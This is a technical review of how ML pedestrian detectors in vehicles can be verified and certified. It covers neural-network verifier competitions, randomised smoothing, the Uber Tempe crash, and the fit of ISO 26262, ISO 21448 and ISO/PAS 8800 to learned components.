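Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner left more than a third of their problems unsolved. The people who set the problems removed many easy ones, so these figures don't show what share of ordinary images a verifier could handle.

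The traffic-sign classifiers, which round most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save memory, come closest to a road application. The 45 problems test each of nine images at five limits on how much the pixels can change, and no program proved robustness in any of them.

The YOLO results are more encouraging. The property requires at least one rectangle to keep identifying the same object with enough confidence, which is close to what a pedestrian detector needs. But the network is a cut-down version of YOLOv2 that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. At that scale, SMIRK's adult at 78 metres would be about two pixels tall.

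### Mistakes by the verifiers themselves

A sound method can still produce wrong results if the program that implements it has bugs. Eight of the 13 programs lost points for wrong results or missing counterexamples, including the winner, which did so once. Agate had 955 such results, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, lost no points and solved 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

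A verifier's mistakes can be hard to detect. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the competition's winner. Most of the problems with known counterexamples had already been removed from that set, so a program that always answered "proved" might have got the same score. Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT lost points for ten results on other sets.

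Rounding also causes disagreements. On the cruise-control network, the winner reported 34 proofs, while two other programs each reported 17 counterexamples. There were only 50 problems, so at least one received both verdicts, yet no program lost points. This is probably because the rules accept a counterexample if its output comes within 0.0001 of violating the property, but do not use such a counterexample to penalise a program that claims a proof. An assessor who receives a proof should therefore ask which program produced it and how that program handles rounding. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

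### The price of a provable network

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One VNN-COMP set uses networks trained this way. The best of them on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 classifies 57.19% of unaltered images correctly. α,β-CROWN can prove that 35.49% of all test images keep their correct label under any allowed change. RobustBench's best model scores 75.28% at the same limit, but without a proof.

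A better verifier would barely reduce this gap. The existing verifier ran out of time on only 1.34% of the images for this network, so solving all of them could raise the proven share to 36.83% at most. Further progress at this limit has to come mainly from better networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues build a new classifier g from any classifier f, without analysing the inside of the network. The new classifier returns the class that f returns most often when random noise is added to the image. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for each colour value.

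If f returns the most common class with probability p_A, and all other answers count as a second class, then g gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 size below the certified radius:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For p_A = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 and colour values that run from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

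To see why this works, suppose f answers "pedestrian" for 99% of the noisy copies. An attacker who changes the image shifts the whole cloud of copies. In the worst case, all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. Even then, a change of size d leaves the probability of "pedestrian" at no less than:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

With these values, the probability is at least 91% after a change of 0.25 and at least 63% after a change of 0.5. This lower bound falls to 50% at 0.58, beyond which "pedestrian" may no longer be the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues prove that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

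The formula is exact, but nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the guarantee is statistical. The program first classifies 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common class. It then classifies another 100,000 to calculate a lower confidence limit for p_A. If this limit is 0.5 or less, the program abstains. Otherwise it uses the limit in place of p_A in the formula. Cohen and colleagues set the confidence level so that each image has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a radius that is too large. For 10,000 images, this allows up to ten such errors on average.

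The number of copies makes a large difference to the certified radius, even when the same share of them agree. If 99,000 out of 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 0.989 and the certified radius is about 0.57. If 99 out of 100 agree, the limit is about 0.911 and the radius is about 0.34.

Smoothing works with networks of any size. In 2019 it was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet pictures. With σ = 0.25, it classified 49% of the pictures correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, and accuracy without an attack was 67%. For a radius of 3, the best setting was σ = 1, which certified 12% of the pictures and reduced accuracy without an attack to 44%.

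Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on the graphics card used in the experiments. Classifying a picture from 100 noisy copies, without certifying the result, took 0.15 seconds, during which a car at 70 km/h travels nearly three metres. With only 100 copies, the program abstained on 12% of the pictures. An attacker can also make it abstain more often by making changes within the certified radius. In a system like SMIRK, abstaining would have the same effect as missing a person.

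### From one label to a rectangle

Object detectors are harder to certify than classifiers because they produce rectangles as well as classes. The usual measure of a rectangle's accuracy is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and correct rectangles divided by the total area they cover. *VerifIoU* (2024) carries interval bounds through this calculation for a network that draws a rectangle around an airport runway. The method handles only one rectangle per image, and the paper leaves YOLO and the removal of duplicate rectangles to future work.

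Median smoothing adapts randomised smoothing to detectors and gives guarantees for both box coordinates and classes. *LipSSD* (2026) describes such methods as difficult to deploy where a detector must respond quickly, and notes that formal verification is not yet applicable to large detection models. *COMMIT* (2024) extends smoothing to systems that combine several sensors, and calculates a lower bound on the overlap between the predicted and true boxes.

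### A region of pixels compared with a road requirement

Formal verification can match a requirement most closely when a network's inputs are physical quantities. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write a property that covers a range of encounters. A pedestrian detector takes pixels as input, and without a specification of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, a proof can only cover a small region around each labelled photograph.

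Even a moderate darkening falls far outside such a region. Lowering every value in a colour image of 752 by 480 pixels by 0.1 is an ℓ2 change of about 104, or about 180 times the certified radius of 0.58. Enlarging the region doesn't help. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) points out that a region large enough to include a night-time version of an image also includes images that no camera could produce. A network may fail on some of those and still work at night.

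Robustness does not guarantee correctness. A detector that never reports a person gives the same answer throughout every input region, so the property being verified must require the answer to be correct as well as unchanged.

### Proofs about lighting, fog and camera movement

Researchers have tried to describe the region of inputs to be verified by a few meaningful settings, such as brightness, instead of by separate pixels. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) adds layers in front of the network that turn a setting into the corresponding pixel changes, so an existing verifier can check a range of settings.

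VNN-COMP includes two problem sets of this type. In one, a generative network slants handwritten digits, and the winner solved all 72 problems, 64 of them with proofs. These proofs cover only the distortions that the generator can produce. In the other, a camera moves or turns in an indoor scene. The winner proved 93 of the 100 problems and found six counterexamples, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 70 km/h covers in about half a microsecond.

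Work on vehicle control has mostly used small networks. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) checked two controllers with α,β-CROWN in under a second. Both met every specification in the basic check, but one, NvidiaNet, failed a specification once the check included altered images.

Ghalan and colleagues compared proofs with driving in the CARLA simulator. They trained four networks to steer a car at 20 mph, two for a highway and two for an urban main road. For each road, one network learned only from clear conditions and the other also from fog, night and low sun. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons.

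They rendered pairs of images from the same camera positions, one clear and one disturbed, and blended each pair:

x(s) = clear image + s × (disturbed image − clear image), for s from 0 to 1

The verifier then has only one unknown number per position. Ghalan and colleagues divided that number's range into 16 parts and used linear relaxation to bound the change in steering for each. They averaged these changes along the road and set a limit of about 0.84 degrees, the steering error that would take the car out of its lane if it lasted 1.85 seconds.

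Excluding clear conditions, where the change is zero by definition, the verification results matched the simulated driving in ten of 12 cases. In the other two, fog and night on the urban road, the car stayed in its lane but verification failed. The verifier allowed the strength of the disturbance to vary from one position to the next, and some of these combinations actually exceeded the limit. No lap in the simulator had fog that varied in this way.

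The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ghalan and colleagues chose the 1.85 seconds using the highway laps, so the urban road, where four of six cases agreed, is the fairer test. In two of those four, the network trained in clear conditions left its lane in full fog and low sun, although its calculated average error at full strength was within the limit. The verifier refused a certificate because the errors were larger at intermediate strengths, which were never tested by driving. Those errors cannot explain why the car failed at full strength. More likely, the average over the whole road hid a large error in one bend. In another case, the verifier issued a certificate although the car had used up its entire margin of 2.19 feet.

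The blends are also only an approximation. An equal mix of a clear image and a night image may look quite different from dusk. Ghalan and colleagues had already rejected a mathematical fog model because the network reacted much more strongly to it than to the simulator's fog, even though the images looked similar. They left out rain because CARLA renders it with random variation over time.

The SMIRK team could use the same method by rendering each test scene in clear and dark conditions and checking whether the detector finds the pedestrian in every blend of the two images. The team would probably need a smaller detector to get useful bounds. Any counterexample would identify a lighting level to render properly and test. A proof would cover only the blended images of those scenes, not pedestrians whose clothing or posture is missing from the simulator's catalogue.

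## Where ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 fall short for learned components

A supplier that has tested, attacked and partly verified a pedestrian detector still has to show that it followed the safety standards, which for software mainly means Part 6 of ISO 26262. SMIRK's detector consists of hand-written inference code and trained weights. Most of Part 6 suits the code, but the detector's ability to find pedestrians depends almost entirely on the weights.

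### From requirements to coverage

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, went through Part 6 of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement and asked what each one means for a learned component. They recommend that a team first check whether it needs machine learning at all. Engineers can fully specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it with radar or lidar, but they can't do the same for "detect pedestrians within 10 metres". SMIRK needs machine learning by this test. Its radar finds obstacles using ordinary code, but a car that braked for all of them would often brake unnecessarily.

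Hazard analysis works as usual, because a missed pedestrian is dangerous whatever the cause. The difficulty starts when engineers have to refine "identify pedestrians" into a complete specification. Salay and Czarnecki would accept the strongest partial specification the team can write, together with requirements on the data. A partial specification can include:

- a sufficient condition, which identifies things that are almost certainly pedestrians, such as upright objects with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, all properly connected;
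- a necessary condition, such as being under eight feet tall, which rules things out;
- an invariant, which is a change that should not affect the answer, such as added snow. Metamorphic tests use the same idea.

A program can't easily check the sufficient condition, because "leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki suggest a wire-frame model of the body instead, but developers still have to train part of that model from examples.

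The software architecture needs the fewest changes. The network takes an image and outputs rectangles, and engineers can add range checks, plausibility checks or a second channel, as for any other component. But Part 6 also limits component size and requires each component to have a coherent purpose, which is hard to judge for a network whose inner workings nobody can read.

Unit design and coding rules, such as naming conventions, limited use of pointers and a ban on recursion, apply only to the code. If a pedestrian detector's trained weights were replaced with random numbers, it would be useless, but its code would comply just as well. Walk-throughs and inspections have the same limit. Salay and Czarnecki regret this, because anyone could spot bad logic in the detector if the logic were readable.

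Many unit-testing methods still work because they don't depend on how the unit works inside. Testers can divide the inputs into classes, test the boundaries between them (such as a pedestrian at exactly 80 metres) and guess where errors are likely. They can also inject faults by changing weights at random. But Part 6 treats every failed test as serious, whatever the ASIL, because programmers can correct any software error they know about. The standard allows a small failure rate only for hardware, which breaks at random. SMIRK's requirements allow its detector to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, so it could miss 70 out of 1,000 in a test and still meet them. The developers can't correct those 70 misses one at a time, since retraining on them may cause new misses elsewhere.

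Structural coverage is the least meaningful of these checks. In the inference code, ReLU might look like this:

`if (sum > 0) then output = sum else output = 0`

The program runs this line for every neuron, and a single photograph normally produces both positive and negative sums. One image is therefore enough for full branch coverage of the line, and for full MC/DC, because the line has only one condition. Untrained weights would give much the same result. Salay and Czarnecki suggested neuron coverage and the network version of MC/DC as replacements, but neuron coverage tracked faults weakly and inconsistently in later experiments, which undermines their suggestion.

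### How many methods remain usable

Salay and colleagues (2017) counted 75 software methods in Part 6 of ISO 26262, 34 of them for single units. They assessed whether each of the 34 works unchanged for a learned component, needs adapting or doesn't apply. About 40%, or roughly 14 methods, don't apply. Most of these are probably rules about how to write code, since the unit design principles alone make up ten of the 34. Many methods work unchanged, but those that are highly recommended apply mostly at the lower ASILs, where the risk is smaller.

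*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) cites the same analysis as showing that 70% of the highly recommended unit methods are usable or adaptable. That is hard to reconcile with the analysis itself, which puts the inapplicable share at about 40% regardless of how strongly the standard recommends a method. Radlak and colleagues' more important objection is that an applicable method may still do little to prevent the new kinds of failure. Fault injection, for example, shows how the detector behaves with damaged weights, but not whether it recognises people in long coats.

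The 2018 analysis covers 83 methods and measures two problems separately: the missing specification and the unreadable implementation. A recommended method counts once and a highly recommended one twice:

score = total weight of the usable methods / total weight of all the methods

If a group contains one highly recommended and two recommended methods, and only the highly recommended one is usable, the score is 2/4, or 50%. The table gives averages over the four ASILs.

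| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Full specification, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination, but a method would have to remain usable despite both, so the scores can be at most 26% for verification and 52% for testing. Partial specifications would recover some of the loss. All these figures are based on the researchers' judgement of each method, not on experiments, and apply to the 2011 edition of ISO 26262.

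Salay and colleagues proposed in 2017 that ISO 26262 should specify the purpose a method must serve instead of the method itself. For example, the ban on using a variable name twice exists to make code clearer, so the standard could accept any established method that does this. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki proposed 12 new requirements and changes to three existing ones. Developers would have to check the dataset against the requirements set for it, choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and analyse whether the training procedure takes safety into account. They would also have to find out why each test passed or failed, because a detector that recognises pedestrians by the pavement behind them could pass many tests and then miss someone in the middle of the road.

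These proposals improve the development process but don't specify how low the error rate must be. Salay and Czarnecki base the acceptable rate on the safety requirements and their ASIL but don't give a way to calculate it.

Radlak and colleagues preferred to fit machine learning into the documents that ISO 26262 already requires, starting with the definition of the whole vehicle function. They argued that a separate standard would take a lot of work and might contradict existing ones. ISO has since published a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, which includes its own analysis of the gaps.

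### How ISO 21448 describes a missed pedestrian

Under ISO 26262, engineers assume the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 covers functions that are unsafe even without a fault, and its introduction identifies machine learning as an area where this is especially relevant.

ISO (2022) defines a functional insufficiency as an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. Suppose SMIRK's detector is poor at distinguishing dark clothing from a dark background. This performance insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition occurs, such as a person in a dark coat standing in front of a hedge. The detector then reports no pedestrian, which the standard calls an output insufficiency. The resulting hazardous behaviour is the car's failure to brake, which leads to harm if the driver doesn't brake either.

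Developers sort scenarios into four areas, according to whether they know about a scenario and whether it is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: tests show that the car brakes for a man in light clothes at noon | Area 2: tests show that the car doesn't brake for a person in a dark coat by a hedge |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has tested a person on stilts, but the car would brake | Area 3: nobody has tested a person carrying a mattress, and the car wouldn't brake |

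ISO 21448 aims to make area 2 (known hazardous scenarios) and area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) small enough. For a known scenario, developers can improve the detector, restrict the function (for example, to daylight) or hand control to the driver. They look for unknown scenarios through simulation, track tests and long road tests. Any they find move to area 2 and can be dealt with there. The standard also covers monitoring of cars in use, so the search continues after sale.

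ISO 21448 suits a learned component better than Part 6 of ISO 26262 does, because it doesn't require anyone to find a faulty line of code. It covers ordinary glare from emergency lights but not cybersecurity threats, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434. Adversarial stickers would probably fall under ISO/SAE 21434 as well.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software recorded. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

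| Seconds before impact | The software classified her as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
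| 1.5 | unknown object | not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The middle column describes the perception limit. The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never classified her as a pedestrian.

Several design choices made this worse. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, losing the evidence that she was moving sideways. It assigned no goal to unknown objects or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could sometimes predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. Steady braking at 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in that distance, and the software could brake at up to 7 m/s².

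When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to act. Uber had introduced this delay because it was worried about false alarms, which cause ghost braking in SMIRK. The software was also designed not to brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres away when the software detected the emergency, and immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But the software could increase the braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so even without the delay the car would have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

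Human oversight also failed. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

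In ISO 21448's terms, the unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, and the lack of a goal for someone crossing outside a crosswalk was arguably an insufficiency of specification. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as an inattentive driver, and ISO gives the example of a driver-monitoring camera that fails to detect inattention. The standard was published after the crash and applies to production cars, so the crash illustrates these ideas but doesn't test the standard.

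After the crash, Uber made changes that didn't require a better classifier. It changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to brake hard even if it can't avoid a collision. It also made Volvo's systems available during automated driving.

### What ISO 21448 leaves open

After listing the hazardous scenarios, a developer still has to decide what the detector must achieve and what data it needs, and ISO 21448 gives little help with this. Salay and Czarnecki, writing while the first version was in preparation, noted that it covered hazards and vehicle tests but had no counterpart to Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software development. Mohseni and colleagues wrote that the 2019 version treats the model as a black box and recommends improving its performance and robustness, which is itself very difficult. The 2022 edition has clauses on testing sensing,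 planning and actuation, but none devoted to training data or models.

It is hard to turn a safety target for the car into a requirement on the model. Suppose a car maker accepts one missed braking in 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian, and the car fails to brake only if the detector misses the person in four successive images. If the detector misses 7% of pedestrians in each image and the misses are independent, the car fails to brake about once in 42,000 encounters (0.07⁴), which is acceptable. If it misses the same 7% of people in every image, the car fails to brake about once in 14 encounters. A requirement on the model therefore has to limit both the number of misses and how much they cluster on particular people or types of people. The data must then include enough people of each type to check this.

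ISO 21448 also leaves developers to decide when unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3) are few enough. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the vehicle-testing standards association ASAM, describes the aim as making the likelihood of meeting one "sufficiently low". ISO defines an acceptance criterion as representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. One of its examples is a rate of one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. The developer has to choose X and show that the car meets that rate, although by definition nobody can list the unknown scenarios.

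After retraining, scenarios can move from area 1 (known and not hazardous) to area 3 (unknown and hazardous) without anyone noticing, because the earlier tests no longer show how the model will behave with its new weights. Developers can easily repeat the recorded tests, but not a year of road tests.

### Networks that drive end to end

Engineers can at least assign these requirements to SMIRK's detector. But an end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into steering or braking commands, without separate components for detecting people, predicting their movements and planning a path. Salay and colleagues argue that the unit level of Part 6 no longer exists in such a network. A researcher may find groups of neurons that seem to respond to pedestrians, but retraining can rearrange them arbitrarily. Salay and colleagues also cite research showing that an end-to-end network sometimes needs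 exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture. They recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage the use of end-to-end networks. They exclude these networks from their 2018 analysis, and Radlak and colleagues exclude them too.

Engineers can instead set a requirement on the car's behaviour. For their end-to-end steering networks, Ghalan and colleagues (2026) derived a limit on steering error from the time the car would take to leave its lane. This approach suits lane keeping because a small steering error is usually harmless. Braking for a pedestrian has no similar tolerance that engineers could check image by image, because the right moment to brake depends on where the person is and where they will go.

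An end-to-end network also makes failures harder to explain. The NTSB could separate the changing classifications from the lost history because Uber's software recorded both. If the car had used a network that produced only steering and braking commands, investigators would have known that it didn't brake, but not whether it had failed to detect the woman or had wrongly predicted that she would stay out of its lane. Engineers would not have known which failure to correct.

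Driving models that use language, such as those attacked in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), can describe the scene as well as choose an action. The model could produce a description such as "pedestrian ahead" without using it to drive, so the description alone does not supply the missing record. Salay and Czarnecki had already distinguished explanations of a model's actual reasoning from learned justifications, and accepted only explanations of actual reasoning as safety evidence. To use the descriptions as evidence, a developer would have to show that changing what the model detects changes both the description and the braking.

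### Making the surrounding system responsible for safety

Arguably, the network doesn't have to meet Part 6 if the system around it keeps the car safe. Salay and Czarnecki recommend this approach where rigorous development of the network is impossible or too expensive. In their safety envelope, a programmed component handles the safety requirement, and the learned component chooses only among the actions it allows. For example, the programmed component could keep the car from hitting any obstacle, while the network recognises pedestrians so that the car can give them more room.

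The Tempe crash supports this reply. The sensors detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact, and a rule based on its position and movement, whatever its classification, could have started braking in time. The rule would have needed the object's history, which ordinary programming can store.

SMIRK shows the limits of the approach. Its programmed part can calculate that the car will hit an object, but only the network can classify the object as a person. Braking for every object would miss fewer people but cause more unnecessary braking, which can also kill. Salay and Czarnecki's claim that the envelope can guarantee safety with a "zero error rate" assumes that the obstacle sensors make no mistakes.

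A simplex architecture switches to a simple, cautious rule when the network's confidence is low. For example, if the detector is unsure about an object, the car could treat it as a pedestrian if it is under eight feet tall. Applying the rule only to doubtful cases reduces unnecessary braking, but it doesn't help when the network misses a pedestrian and its confidence is high.

Relying on the surrounding system is therefore easiest to justify where engineers can replace "avoid pedestrians" with "avoid obstacles" without making the car brake too often. A slow delivery vehicle could probably accept many unnecessary stops, but a car at 70 km/h with traffic behind it could not. An end-to-end network can also have a programmed safety envelope, but the manufacturer would still have to build a separate obstacle detector for it, and could assign the safety requirement to that detector.

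## What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of AI in road vehicles

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, adapts the two older standards to systems that use AI. It builds on ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It replaces neither, so a car maker putting a detector like SMIRK's into production would work with all three.

A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is a document that ISO publishes when an industry needs guidance before a full International Standard is ready. It requires less agreement among ISO's members than a standard does, and ISO must turn it into a standard or withdraw it within six years. ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the 172-page ISO/PAS 8800. The free preview contains the introduction and the table of contents. Engineers who have used the document describe parts of the rest in their papers, but for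 several clauses and annexes only the titles are public.

### Scope and exclusions

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It excludes systems unique to special vehicles, such as those for drivers with disabilities. It covers more than driving functions, and ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance, which ISO 21448 does not cover. It also covers AI used as a safety mechanism, such as a trained network that checks the camera image for unfamiliar content.

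The document covers how AI outside the vehicle, such as a roadside camera that reports pedestrians to passing cars, can affect the vehicle's safety, but not how that AI is developed. It also gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, such as a network that labels training images, whose mistakes would enter the training data. Most of the text concerns machine learning in general rather than the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

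Hazard analysis is also out of scope. Engineers carry it out for the whole vehicle under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific standard, such as ISO/TS 5083 for automated driving. The SMIRK team would therefore rate missed pedestrians and ghost braking as before, and would start applying ISO/PAS 8800 once it had assigned safety requirements to the detector.

An AI component may need to follow ISO/PAS 8800 even if ISO 26262 assigns it no ASIL. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the car is on a similar road beside the motorway, the software may misjudge its position and offer the function anyway. Abbaspour and colleagues rate this hazard at 2 out of 3 for both severity and controllability, but the situation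 is rare enough that ISO 26262 assigns no ASIL. They read ISO 21448 as requiring further assessment of any hazard with severity and controllability above zero, however rare. They conclude that an AI component that could cause such a hazard should follow ISO/PAS 8800.

### AI system, AI component and AI model

ISO/PAS 8800 distinguishes three levels (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*). The AI system is the whole AI-based element. It contains one or more AI components, each either an AI model or a step that processes data before or after the model. The AI model, such as a trained network with its weights, makes inferences.

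The AI system and the AI model fall under ISO/PAS 8800. The complete vehicle function stays under ISO 26262, as do all parts outside the AI system and any ordinary code inside it. SMIRK would divide up like this:

| Part of SMIRK | Level | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, time-to-collision code and brake command | outside the AI system | ISO 26262 |
| Pedestrian detector as a whole | AI system | ISO/PAS 8800 |
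| Code that prepares the image and removes duplicate rectangles | AI component, but not a model | ISO 26262 |
| Trained YOLO network | AI model | ISO/PAS 8800 |

ISO 21448 applies too, because SMIRK depends on a camera to understand its surroundings.

This division deals with part of the difficulty that Salay and Czarnecki described. An assessor can apply Part 6 of ISO 26262 to the code, where it works, without treating the result as evidence about the weights. But some faults come from a mismatch between the code and the network. Suppose the network was trained on pixel values between 0 and 1, and the code in the car supplies values between 0 and 255. The detector will fail even if the code meets its specification and the network passes its tests. Testing the assembled AI system therefore matters as much as testing its parts.

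### Tracing an error to its cause

ISO proposes a causal model of where functional insufficiencies come from, and derives safety requirements and risk reduction measures from it. UL Solutions, a certification company, describes the model as a cause-and-effect chain for identifying root causes. The clause also sorts root causes into classes and errors by their effect on safety, but the classes themselves are not public. For the person in a dark coat, a chain might look like this:

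1. The data requirements mention children and construction workers but not dark clothing.
2. The training set contains few people in dark coats.
3. The trained network gives such people low confidence scores.
4. The detector reports no pedestrian, and the car does not brake.

ISO 21448 already has terms for the last two steps. The first two are more useful to developers, who can correct a data requirement and collect more images but can't correct individual weights by hand. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers random hardware errors, which originate outside these steps. For example, a memory fault might change a weight in a detector that had been working correctly.

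### Deriving safety requirements

According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers derive the requirements on an AI system from several sources:

- its functional requirements;
- the safety requirements that the vehicle's engineers have assigned to it;
- the definition of its input space, meaning the range of inputs it has to handle;
- safety-related properties, such as robustness;
- safety analyses;
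- insufficiencies that come to light in operation.

A worked example covers the software that decides whether a car is on a suitable road. It starts from the requirement that the car use diverse sensing to confirm this. For robustness, accuracy must fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by five metres or the camera image is noisy. For fairness, accuracy may vary by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas and between wet and dry roads. The safety analysis leads to a further requirement that the software calculate a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

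Abbaspour and colleagues chose these numbers as a proof of concept, and two of them show how easily such requirements become ambiguous. The software must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the software makes 180,000 in ten hours, so a 1% error rate would allow 1,800 errors. The two limits make sense together only if the second counts something else, such as errors that last for several seconds.

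SMIRK could supplement its overall limit of 7% with a fairness requirement of this kind, such as a limit on the difference between the miss rates for children and adults. The team would have to decide which groups to compare, and the requirement would not protect any group they overlooked.

Skoglund and colleagues list possible reasons why an AI system cannot meet its requirements, including a lack of suitable data, poor generalisation to new conditions and insufficient evidence. When this happens, the developers go back to the engineers responsible for the vehicle, who can restrict the operating conditions, add a different type of sensor or change the requirements. If SMIRK's detector proved unreliable at dusk, for example, the vehicle engineers could limit the function to daylight.

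### Design measures and the dataset lifecycle

A clause and an annex of ISO/PAS 8800 cover architectural and development measures. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) lists redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (adding altered copies of training images) among the recommended measures. The headings in ISO's August 2024 draft give a fuller list, which includes images unlike the training data, gradual changes in the road environment, robust learning and the calibration of confidence scores.

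The draft also has a heading on safety in the "target execution environment", meaning the computer in the car. Developers often round a network's weights or shrink the network so that it runs fast enough on a small chip. The modified network may miss people the original detected, so test results for the original are only indirect evidence about the network in the car.

ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a lifecycle for data in which developers write requirements for the dataset, design it, collect and label the images, verify and validate the result, and maintain it. They also carry out a dataset safety analysis to find shortcomings in the data that could make the car unsafe. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar framework for perception systems. BSI, the British standards body, has published a use case for ISO/PAS 8800 with chapters on safety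 requirements, data and component design.

Verifying SMIRK's dataset would include checking that it contains every required viewing angle and distance. Validating it would mean asking whether those were the right requirements. The current dataset could pass verification but fail validation, because it contains no girls and no female road workers.

Each AI safety requirement must be linked in both directions to the matching dataset requirements. This extends the traceability of ISO 26262 to the data. An assessor who asks how the team dealt with dark clothing can follow the link to a data requirement and then to the images. The links do not extend to the network's weights, so the team still has to test whether the network learned to recognise dark clothing.

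### Verification, coverage and robustness testing

Verification covers the AI system by itself. "AI system safety validation", a term with a special meaning in this document, checks whether the AI system's safety requirements achieve their purpose once the AI system is part of the larger system. For SMIRK, verification would measure the 7% miss rate, and validation would test whether a car with such a detector brakes in time. The clause also compares virtual with physical testing.

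It is unclear what ISO/PAS 8800 says about neuron coverage and similar criteria. No heading in its table of contents mentions them, and the text of the section on methods for testing the AI component, which is about two pages long, is not public. Skoglund and colleagues list seven test methods they consider suitable for AI systems, including robustness testing, statistical testing and searches guided by the network's gradients, but not neuron coverage. They do not attribute the list to ISO/PAS 8800, so the document may not contain the same methods.

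ISO/PAS 8800 has no separate heading for coverage, although an older technical report on testing AI-based systems, TR 29119-11, does. That report has separate sections on neuron coverage, sign-sign coverage and four related measures, and another on how effective such measures are (ISO/IEC, 2020). The public parts of ISO/PAS 8800 do not specify a particular level for any of them. Experimental evidence suggests that doing so would add little, since a handful of images could meet a fixed target for neuron coverage.

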